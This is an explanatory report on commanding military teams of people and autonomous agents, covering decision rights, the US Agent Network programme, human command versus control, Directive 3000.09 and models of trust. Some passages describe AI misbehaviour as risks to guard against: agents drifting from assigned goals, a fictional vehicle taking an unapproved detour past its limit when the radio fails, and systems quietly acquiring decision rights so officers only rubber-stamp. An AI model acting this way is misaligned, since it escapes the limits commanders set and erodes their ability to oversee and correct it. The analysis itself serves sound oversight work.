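# Commanding military teams of people and autonomous agents: trust, explanation and unpredictability

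## What command and control is, and what changes when machines join

Command and control means deciding what a military force should achieve, telling its parts what to do, and rearranging them when events don't go to plan. For most of history, people did all of this. Armed forces now give some of it to robots and computer programs, which monitor events, plan, coordinate and recommend actions, and sometimes act without a person approving each step.

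Command means setting purpose, priorities, rules and roles for a force, and answering for the result. Suppose a battalion of some 600 soldiers has orders to keep a river bridge open until a relief convoy crosses at dawn. Its colonel commands when she explains what the bridge is for, ranks keeping it intact above chasing the enemy, forbids artillery fire near the village on the far bank, and assigns one company to the bridge and another to the road. If a shell hits the village, her superiors will hold her accountable, whoever fired it. Control means adjusting what the force does as the situation changes. The colonel exercises control when a scout reports vehicles to the north at three in the morning and she sends a platoon to meet them.

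Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, adopt the official US definition, which defines command and control together as the "exercise of authority and direction" by a designated commander. They value it partly because it leaves open who, or what, performs each function. An analyst can therefore describe a program taking over part of an officer's work without first deciding whether doctrine allows it.

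The colonel cannot foresee everything, so she also gives her commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end. Here, the intent is that the convoy must reach the town by morning because the town is out of food, and that the bridge must still be standing afterwards. A platoon leader who loses radio contact and finds the road flooded can use this intent to decide what to do next. Mission command is a style of command in which the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Some decisions are still kept at a higher level. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision. In this operation, the captain at the bridge may open fire on an approaching boat, but only the colonel may blow up the bridge.

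Her staff does much of the thinking. These officers collect information, work out times and supplies, and draft plans. They might bring her two candidate plans, called courses of action: guard the near bank only, or put a company across the river. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, argue that commanders depend on staffs because military decisions have become too complex and fast-moving for any individual to grasp alone. They also describe how a headquarters checks that its subordinates have understood. In a confirmation brief, a subordinate restates the mission and the intent. In a back brief, he goes through his detailed plan, its risks and what he still needs. Madison and colleagues blame reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings for the confusion at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, where an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine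 unit.

### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

A battalion can hold the same bridge under different command arrangements. In 2006 David Alberts and Richard Hayes proposed describing such arrangements along three dimensions, which Richard and colleagues take up. These are the allocation of decision rights (who decides what), the patterns of interaction (who talks to whom) and the distribution of information (who knows what). In one arrangement, the colonel makes every choice, the companies talk only to her headquarters, and nobody else sees the drone video. In another, the two company captains decide for themselves, talk to each other directly and watch the same video. The second arrangement copes better if the link to headquarters fails, but the first may be safer if a single careless shot could widen the war.

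Software can move a headquarters along all three dimensions without anyone deciding to reorganise it. Suppose a program assembles the colonel's picture of the enemy and chooses which sensors to query. If it queries sensors to the north but none covering the south road, it affects what she can decide about, and Richard and colleagues count that choice of sources as a decision right. If the program splits its work among other programs and merges their answers, it replaces conversations between staff officers. If it keeps a memory from one watch to the next, the morning shift receives context that the night shift never handed over. Richard and colleagues reasoned from the properties of such systems and ran no trials, so their analysis provides a list of what to look for in a real headquarters but no estimate of how large the shifts are.

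### Robots, software agents and decision-support systems

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that pursues an assigned goal and chooses its own steps. At the bridge, a robot might be a small uncrewed vehicle that patrols the far bank. A software agent might watch radio traffic all night and redirect sensors when something looks odd. A decision-support system gives a person information or recommendations, such as a ranking of three routes for the convoy, and the person decides. Such a system may itself consist of software agents, in which case the person makes the final choice after the agents have made many smaller ones.

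Each of these machines differs from a human subordinate in its own way. The colonel can risk the robot where she would not risk a soldier, but it is also a physical object that the enemy can capture or jam. The decision-support system has no formal authority, so it cannot disobey, and its failures show up in the colonel's own decisions. The software agent is the hardest to classify because it can do a staff officer's work but has none of the ties that bind an officer to the organisation.

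Those ties matter because armies steer people with promotion, reprimand, reputation and, in the end, the court martial. A machine has no career and nobody can punish it, so any blame for its errors has to fall on the people who bought, approved, configured or used it. Unlike a lieutenant, the same program can also run in forty battalions at once, and any flaw in it is then present in all forty. People change slowly, but a supplier can replace a program overnight, leaving the colonel with six months' experience of a version that is no longer there. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with a lasting memory can drift away from the system that testers examined, even if nobody updates it.

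### What Kott and Alberts expected in 2017

Eleven years after his work with Hayes, Alberts returned to the question with Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) expected that within a decade, probably less, organisations would have to work with ever more "intelligent things", their name for robots and software agents with some autonomy, and that people would make up a shrinking share of the workforce. They treated this as a problem of organisational design. Good practice gives a decision right to someone who is competent to decide, can deal with the others involved and has the necessary information, and NATO research had found that no single arrangement suits every mission. This raises the questions of how to assign decision rights when some of the candidates are machines, and whether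 the military habit of delegating to the lowest practical level, which depends on trust, can extend to them. The article is a short, informed forecast that compares people with machines function by function. It reports no experiment, but nine years later much of it can be checked.

On command, they criticised people for stating their intent vaguely, leaving assumptions unspoken and bending priorities to suit themselves. They expected machines to keep to formally stated goals and flag inconsistent ones, but thought people would find it "difficult and infuriating" to be as formal as machines require. Agents built on large language models take instructions in ordinary language, so a planner can now state an objective in plain words and leave out the steps. But these agents may keep to their goals less reliably than expected. Richard and colleagues say such agents typically adjust their priorities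 as circumstances change, without instruction, and that the new goals may diverge from the assigned one.

Kott and Alberts also suspected that machines would be poor at the informal reorganising people do all the time, such as setting up ad hoc groups and shifting roles. Agents now routinely split a task and pass the parts to other agents. By October 2026 an Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, though the team was still only a plan, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

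They expected machines to do especially well at control. People get overloaded with information, take time to give up a mistaken picture, and wait for approval from above. Machines would recalculate at once, without bias toward earlier decisions, though their speed would make them hard for people to follow and trust. The point about speed still holds, but the claim that machines would lack this bias is less certain, because an agent that keeps its planning history may build each new option on the old ones, as in a planning scenario that Richard and colleagues outline.

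Sensemaking is the work of gathering data, understanding the situation, predicting and deciding. Kott and Alberts expected machines to handle huge volumes of data quickly, consistently and without bias, but to miss clever deceptions and situations that fit no existing model. They also expected machines to struggle to explain their reasoning or tell a compelling story about it. That forecast is out of date with regard to language, because language models can easily write a clear rationale. The rationale may not match the process that produced the recommendation, however, and Richard and colleagues note that even developers cannot interpret these models' internal mechanisms. The expectation of consistency also needs revising, because small variations add up in a long chain of steps where each output feeds the next, and the same starting point can lead to substantially different results.

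In Kott and Alberts's scheme, execution includes coordinating with others and resolving disputes over resources. They thought machines would negotiate poorly with people and somewhat better with one another. The first claim was in doubt by 2022, when Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in ordinary language, placed in the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league. But Diplomacy is a board game with fixed rules and a fixed score. Two captains arguing over the last fuel truck draw on years of acquaintance and on preferences neither will state, so it would be rash to treat that kind of bargaining as solved.

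### Agent Network

The United States is now putting agents of this kind into its command system. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Defense, rebranded the Department of War under the Trump administration, announced a programme called Agent Network on 25 June 2026; the main official account is *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates AI tools. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". On its website, the CDAO describes uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"; the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Federal News Network's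 *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described the aim as embedding agents in systems such as Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that merges data for commanders and speeds up targeting.

The Department of War stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is consistent with the defence strategy documents summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in which decisions stay with authorised people. By this description, Agent Network is a decision-support system made of software agents, and commanders are guaranteed only the last decision right in the chain. An agent that selects what to scan, what counts as a critical development and which options to present has narrowed a commander's options before the commander sees them.

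The Department also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not say who would test the system or what standard it must meet. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, each project in this family must have one accountable leader and a monthly review by the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The Department does not appear to have published test results, user numbers or a fielding date for the programme itself by early December 2026. Richard and colleagues, writing in August, still had only the launch announcement as a source.

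More is public about the systems around the Agent Network programme. Cameron Stanley, who heads the digital and AI office, told a House subcommittee in May that the Department's general AI platform had already deployed over 60,000 agents (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme admitted that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

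The offices that might do the checking are short of people. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published by the congressional watchdog GAO five days after the launch, found that staff cuts had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's operational test office to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The defence secretary had ordered that office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and it was back up to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Other bodies may still test Agent Network, but these shortages make the promise of rigour harder to accept on its own.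 A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) described in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

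### Trust, explanation and unpredictability

Suppose that at three in the morning, such a system in the colonel's headquarters recommends moving the platoon south, away from the vehicles the scout has just reported. Whether she follows the recommendation depends on her trust in the system, meaning her expectation that it will do what is needed when something is at risk. That trust depends partly on her temperament and experience, but also on other people. Someone must have recorded how good the earlier recommendations were, and someone on the night staff needs ten free minutes to check this one. If her superiors would punish her more severely for overruling the machine than for following it, she will tend to follow it whatever she privately thinks.

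She may also want to know why. The system can produce a paragraph of reasons at once, but she has to judge whether they are the real ones and whether she has time to read them. The captain who must move the platoon needs a shorter explanation about the ground in front of him, and an investigator a month later needs a log. Standing procedures should set out who receives which explanation and who may delay an order until one arrives, because the colonel cannot work this out during the night.

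The system may also do something nobody foresaw, such as redirecting every drone to the south road because of a pattern in old data. This confuses the officer on watch, but the battalion can recover if he has the authority to switch the system off, the colonel has kept a platoon in reserve, and someone told her about last week's update. When forty battalions run the same program, they can all misdirect their drones at once, and no single colonel is in a position to notice that the others have made the same error.

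## Stating intent and dividing decisions between people and machines

Handing a task to a machine takes five steps. A commander states her intent, someone turns it into goals and limits the machine can use, she chooses which decisions the machine may make alone, the machine acts, and people review the result. Briefing a lieutenant is much the same, except that a lieutenant can fill gaps in the order from years of shared training, while a machine has only what its designers and data supplied.

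### From the order to the review

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) follows these steps through a fictional evacuation. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out an aircraft, and a conventional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the casualty to a field hospital. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden track under trees, and a well-hidden path that is slow and steep. The commander picks the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, and to "notify me with a recommendation" if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

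The order itself leaves out some of the commander's meaning. Its purpose is to save a life, but it ranks concealment above speed and gives no instruction for what to do if the casualty's pulse starts to fall halfway through the trip. A human driver would probably guess what the commander wanted.

Turning the wish to avoid delay into a limit of 5% loses more meaning, because the vehicle receives the number without the reason for it. If the commander chose 5% because of the surgery, a vehicle running ahead of schedule could safely accept 7%. If the worry was enemy patrols beyond the track, even 2% might be too much. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a real mission would need the intent in a form a machine can act on, and they point to Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for teams of people and machines. Such a vocabulary contains only the reasons that someone enters. A language model can take the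 spoken sentence directly, but the commander cannot inspect how the model translates it.

The vehicle returns a back brief, confirming the mission, the route and the main constraints. This would catch a misheard number, but it is weaker evidence of how the vehicle will behave in a case the order left out. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires and scales, and have not defined what the machine's share would be.

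The division of decisions is also incomplete. The vehicle may change its speed and sensor settings, but it must notify the commander of longer detours. The instruction to notify does not specify whether the vehicle must wait for an answer, or what it should do if the radio fails.

On the road, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3% and stays within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%, which exceeds the limit. The vehicle sends its recommendation, but the message fails in a radio dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the initiative of a good subordinate. One could equally describe it as a machine setting aside a limit when nobody could object. The right description depends on things the vehicle's sensors may not show, such as whether the commander knew of mines along the detour.

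The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway through the detour. The soldier reaches the hospital, and the vehicle's software reviews the mission to improve its future performance. The good outcome makes the detour look correct, and the late approval in the log can easily be mistaken for prior permission. If the software learns to repeat the choice, it may treat the next commander's 5% as 7%. A person would have to compare the vehicle's choice with what the commander wanted and knew at the time. The story is invented, so it helps identify weak points in a delegation but is not evidence that a vehicle could carry one out.

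### Mission command, principle by principle

Most Western armies say they practise mission command, and their doctrines list similar principles for it. In 2020 Robert Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, judged which of these principles could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues revised his judgements for the principles that appear most often in six bodies of doctrine.

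| Principle | Bunker's verdict for machines | Revised verdict of Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Mission orders and commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The upgrades are based on recent progress in AI, a review of the literature and the evacuation story, whose authors decided how well the vehicle would perform. They are reasoned opinions, and some are better supported than others.

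Mutual trust fails between a commander and an autonomous vehicle because the vehicle does not trust the commander. A soldier takes a risk partly because she expects her commander to back her if it goes wrong, and a vehicle has no such expectation. The commander can still have confidence in the vehicle. Soldiers, however, may read too much into its behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. The platoon takes this for affection and treats the vehicle like a working dog.

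Even one-way confidence in an agent has to be narrower than confidence in a person. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants units to qualify agents on specific mission tasks. He learned mission command in the military and now applies it, as a hobby, to dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware. He cites results from the evaluator METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model from three years earlier had completed. An officer who can plan a river crossing can presumably read a map, but a commander cannot assume that an agent that can do a harder task can also do an easier one.

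On shared understanding, Bunker's "yes and no" seems more accurate than the "yes" of Hepworth and colleagues, who require only a working model of the mission, its goals and its constraints. Such a model may be enough for driving to a hospital, but doctrine requires a common understanding of the problem, which would include what to do about wounded civilians lying beside the track.

Mission orders are the easiest principle to transfer to machines, since planning software has long worked from goals and constraints without a prescribed method. Machines now interpret a commander's stated intent quite well, but unstated intent is still a problem, which grows with the length and breadth of the mission.

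Disciplined initiative means acting without orders when the plan no longer fits, while staying inside the commander's intent. People learn the limits of that initiative from training, from their unit's habits and from watching what happens to colleagues. For machines, Hepworth and colleagues propose that engineers and officers shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences. They concede that nobody may be able to predict those choices in every circumstance. Their own example is hard to reconcile with the verdict of "functionally bounded", because the vehicle's 5% limit stopped holding as soon as the radio failed.

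The unanimous "yes" on whether machines can accept risk looks too generous. Software can estimate the chance of detection, breakdown or delay, often better than a tired officer can. But accepting a risk also means being willing to answer for it, and that responsibility stays with the commander who chose the track.

Armies also differ in how much they trust their human subordinates, and this affects how they use new equipment. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, give the example of France in 1940. French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, so they kept to defensive methods. Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from major to major general, because they expected the officers' shared beliefs to shape the use of autonomous machines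 as much as the machines' abilities would. By the same reasoning, an army that keeps decisions at the top with human subordinates will probably do the same with robots.

### Human control or human command

For more than a decade, diplomats and campaigners have debated autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw four recurring elements from earlier reviews: operators need training and clear information; they must be able to step in, with enough time to understand what they are seeing; the weapon must be predictable and reliable; and a system of accountability must cover its whole life, from design to retirement.

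Hepworth and colleagues want to replace this with meaningful human command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out the rest. Devitt introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different idea, the advance control directive, modelled on the documents in which patients record beforehand which treatments they would accept.

The best argument for command is that control often fails in war. An enemy jams radio links, so a machine that needs constant supervision stops being useful when the fighting is worst. The link also gives the enemy something to find and attack, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine attractive. And armies already know how to hold a commander to account for a delegated task. Lacey (2026) takes the case for command to its extreme in *Humanity's Last Order*, arguing that any force will lose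 if it keeps people "in the loop", approving each action, or "on the loop", watching with the power to stop it. This is an untested forecast, and it depends on the arrival of AI that equals people at every cognitive task.

The best argument for control is that an order can go out of date. A commander who limits a drone to one road at midnight does not know that refugees will be walking along it at three. The mistake will go uncorrected unless someone can see the road and stop the drone. Control also makes accountability fairer, because the person held responsible had a real chance to prevent the harm. As Hepworth and colleagues define control, the operator needs enough knowledge and time to intervene but need not steer the machine, even though they call it a form of micromanagement.

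So the two camps disagree mainly about machines that nobody can contact. Command is probably enough for a supply vehicle, since a mistake would likely mean losing the vehicle. Giving up the power to intervene is much harder to defend for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because a great deal can change between the order and the strike. Command also needs limits that hold under pressure, and testing has to show whether they do.

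The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems has moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the setting. It also leaves governments free to disagree about what is appropriate in each case.

### Allocation as a contract

Both ideas concern a commander and her machine, but a machine's choices also affect the people working next to it, who may have had no say in its orders. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers long assigned tasks by matching them to such lists. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating an allocation as, in effect, a contract between the agent that performs a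 function and the agents it affects.

Suppose a patrol robot guards the far bank of the colonel's river, and a platoon behind it can sleep only because the robot is there. The robot is programmed to investigate strange noises. A contract might let it leave its post for at most five minutes, but require it to warn the platoon first and stay if the platoon leader refuses. An order that concerned only headquarters and the robot could easily fail to account for the platoon.

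Baber and colleagues let the contract change during a mission as trust changes. They break trust into capability (whether the agent can do the job now, from where it is), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). If teammates have little trust in the most capable agent, the job may go to the next best agent, provided it also respects those limits.

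The researchers tried the idea in a simulated maze with four software agents: a leader, a token collector, a gate-user and a neutral helper. A red square is a token for the collector to pick up, but it stops the leader and the gate-user, so an agent that sees a teammate stop on red cannot tell why unless the teammate sends a message. Trust scores rose and fell during the runs, as the researchers had assumed they would. But the researchers had set the capability ratings themselves, and no people took part, so the simulation illustrates the scheme but is not evidence of whether soldiers would accept it.

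A contract also needs parties who can agree to it and answer for breaking it. The unconscious soldier in the evacuation vehicle could not consent to the detour. Baber and colleagues would have the whole team share accountability when a person relies too heavily on machines and the mission fails. That is sensible when investigators are looking for causes, but it is a poor rule for deciding who must answer for the failure, because nobody would bear the machine's share of the blame.

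### Three decisions on one morning

Suppose the relief convoy has crossed the bridge and the colonel's battalion now leads an attack northwards. One platoon screens the main attack by watching the open flank and warning of any counter-attack. Software proposes rerouting a supply vehicle, moving the screening platoon to another task, and striking a truck with a drone. Kott and Alberts would ask who is competent to make each decision and who has the information. It also matters whether anyone can reverse the decision and who must answer for it.

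Choosing the route is a good decision to delegate to the vehicle. Its software can compare slopes, distances and fuel faster than a driver can, and its sensors provide the latest information about the track. If the choice is poor, the vehicle can usually turn round. The transport officer who set the vehicle's limits is responsible for the result. With a casualty on board, a poor choice is harder to reverse, because turning round does not undo the delay to the patient's treatment.

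The transfer looks just as routine on a screen, but it could lose the battle. The software may have the location, fuel and readiness of every platoon, and may correctly report that this one has seen no enemy all morning, but have no record that the company commander agreed to advance only because somebody was watching his flank. Cancelling the transfer takes a minute, but bringing the platoon back may take an hour, and by then the attack will have begun. The colonel is responsible for the attack, so she should decide whether to accept the software's proposal, and the exposed company should hear about it before anyone moves.

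Image recognition may well identify the truck's model better than a soldier can at that distance, but a lawful strike also depends on who is inside, who is nearby, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Some of that information may exist only at headquarters, such as a message that the village is evacuating by road. Nobody can undo the strike once the weapon hits. A person with the authority to order it, and with time to look at the evidence, should decide. A ship's defences against incoming missiles differ because the targets are objects and the crew may have only seconds.

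### Keeping the title and losing the decision

Even if the colonel reserves the decision to transfer the platoon for herself, she may not really control it. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority who knows too little to choose for herself will rationally approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

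In their model, the value of the arrangement to the boss is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − c(E)

B is the value to her of the best option. E is the chance that her own checking reveals which option that is, and c(E) is the cost to her of checking. The subordinate finds something to propose with probability e, and α is the chance that his favourite option is also her best one. If it is not, his favourite is worth nothing to her. When her checking fails, she approves his proposal.

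Suppose B is 100 and a program always has a proposal ready, so e is 1. If α is 0.9, approving everything unread gives the colonel 90, and checking that succeeds half the time raises this to 95, before subtracting the effort of checking. She may reasonably decide that 5 points are not worth it. If α is really 0.6, the same checking raises the value from 60 to 80. But she can only learn α by checking, and she will check less the better the program seems.

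In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good options, which gives the boss a reason to hold back. A program's effort does not drop in that way, so this argument for leaving subordinates alone does not apply to software.

Richard and colleagues describe how the loss could happen in a headquarters. A system proposes new tasks for units all day, and the number an officer must review depends on how fast the system produces them. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because it also rises when the recommendations get better. They suggest recording when officers reject a recommendation and why.

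Agents can also gain decision rights that nobody meant to give them. In the scenario from Richard and colleagues that includes the screening platoon, a system proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the platoon away from the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as "unit transfers" and might test only the harmless one. The system's authority in the scenario extends as far as its software tools allow. If its account can issue transfer orders, it can leave the attack without its screen, regardless of what the commander intended.

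Similarly, Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as events unfold. Changing priorities during an operation is control, so the agent has acquired some control that nobody assigned to it. It may have reordered the priorities because of new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same either way. Lower headquarters then give their units new tasks based on that list. In a third scenario, an ally connects its own system to a coalition network, which changes who exchanges information with whom without a decision by any national authority.

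As a low-effort precaution against these scenarios, a headquarters can treat every software permission as a decision right and record the officer who granted it and the date it lapses.

### Directive 3000.09 and who must answer

The main American policy on giving machines a part in the use of force is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve every target. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

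Under the 2023 text, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Some types are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticised a clause that lets high-level officials waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The review may matter less than it appears to, because the Pentagon stated in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it, according to Breaking Defense.

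On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a continuing dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

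The definition matters because the directive covers only weapons. In the colonel's battalion, the directive would apply to the drone but not to the planning software that moves the screening platoon, although that software could get more people killed. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring much more of this software under the directive.

Criminal law also has a gap, because the doctrine of command responsibility assumes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, to which the United States is not a party, commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If a machine caused the harm, a prosecutor would instead have to examine what the commander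 herself knew about the machine, where she sent it, and whether she could have stopped it.

Hepworth and colleagues respond to worries about a "responsibility gap" by pointing out that people always make a chain of decisions before a machine acts. But those people may include a designer, a tester, a procurement official and a colonel, none of whom knew enough to foresee the harm. Nichols is stricter, arguing that an agent's commander must own every authority and every risk because answerability does not pass to the agent. This rule is clear, but it is fair to the commander only if someone has told her which authorities her software holds.

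## How trust in a machine forms and how it can be made accurate

A commander who must answer for her software must also decide how much to rely on it. Suppose the colonel's battalion has a program that searches drone video and marks enemy tanks. The program's trustworthiness is how well it does this, and her trust is how well she expects it to. Her reliance is whether she orders fire, sends a scout to look, or ignores the mark when one appears. Reliance depends on her alternatives as well as her trust, so she may leave the program unused though she trusts it because a scout is already closer, or use it though she distrusts it because she has no scouts left.

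*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Much later research uses this definition. The paper distinguishes trust from reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, but people act on that intention only if they have time and think the machine is worth the effort. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. So if a log shows that the night staff accepted 95% of a program's recommendations, it records their reliance, which may have come from trust or from a lack of time to check each recommendation.

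Automation bias means following a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject or check it. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) gives the example of a Patriot air-defence crew that trusted its system and shot down a British jet. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Lee and See describe a case close to this, in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

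Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-trial detention would have fallen by 41.9%, with no rise in crime, if judges had followed a program's predictions of who would fail to appear in court.

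A bad outcome does not prove that an officer trusted a machine too much or too little. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation is unlucky if there was no evidence against it, and she is right to overrule a program that is less reliable than her own judgment, even if the outcome is bad.

### Trust for a task and a condition

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches a machine's abilities. Calibration is the overall match, which is poor when someone trusts the machine more than its abilities justify (overtrust) or less (distrust). Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in ability. If a new version of the tank program makes half as many mistakes and the watch officer's trust hardly changes, his trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. An officer whose trust is highly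 specific might trust the program to find vehicles but not to tell a tank from a howitzer, and might trust it less in fog. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still lack resolution and specificity.

People also mean different things when they say they trust a machine. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire to separate these meanings. Its 2021 version, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), has 16 items in four groups. The reliable and capable groups make up performance trust, and the sincere and ethical groups make up moral trust. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with 798 participants, which varied whether a robot gained or lost trust on one of the four. The answers fitted a model with two kinds of trust better than one with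 four, but only about 25 people saw each of the experiment's 32 versions, so finer distinctions may have been hard to detect. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a later version of the questionnaire with five parts.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) applies the distinction to targeting. One system reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of civilians nearby. Another strikes less reliably because its safeguards sometimes prevent it from striking. Wood argues against ranking the two on a single scale of trustworthiness, since a peacekeeping force and a unit fighting another army could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. This seems right, although moral trust in a machine is largely trust in the people who chose its safeguards and in the others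 who can switch them off.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the growth and loss of trust into arithmetic. They treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two quantities, a and b. Good experience adds to a and bad experience adds to b. The mean of the curve is the predicted trust:

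trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a weight s to a, and each failure adds a weight f to b. Guo and Yang found that f was generally larger than s, so a failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it.

The starting values of a and b represent a person's trust in the machine before it has done anything. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, call this dispositional trust, as opposed to trust that comes from the situation or from experience. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China and 25% in the United States said they trusted AI. Another study, however, found that Americans had the most positive views of robots, so nationality is a poor guide to an allied officer's initial trust.

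Suppose the colonel starts with a = b = 2, which gives a trust of 0.50. Each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. The tank program identifies 18 vehicles correctly, which raises a to 20 and her trust to 20/22, or 0.91. Then it marks an inflatable decoy as a tank. This raises b to 5 and lowers her trust to 20/25, or 0.80, although the program has been right 18 times in 19, or about 95% of the time. It would take 30 more successes in a row to bring her trust back to 0.91.

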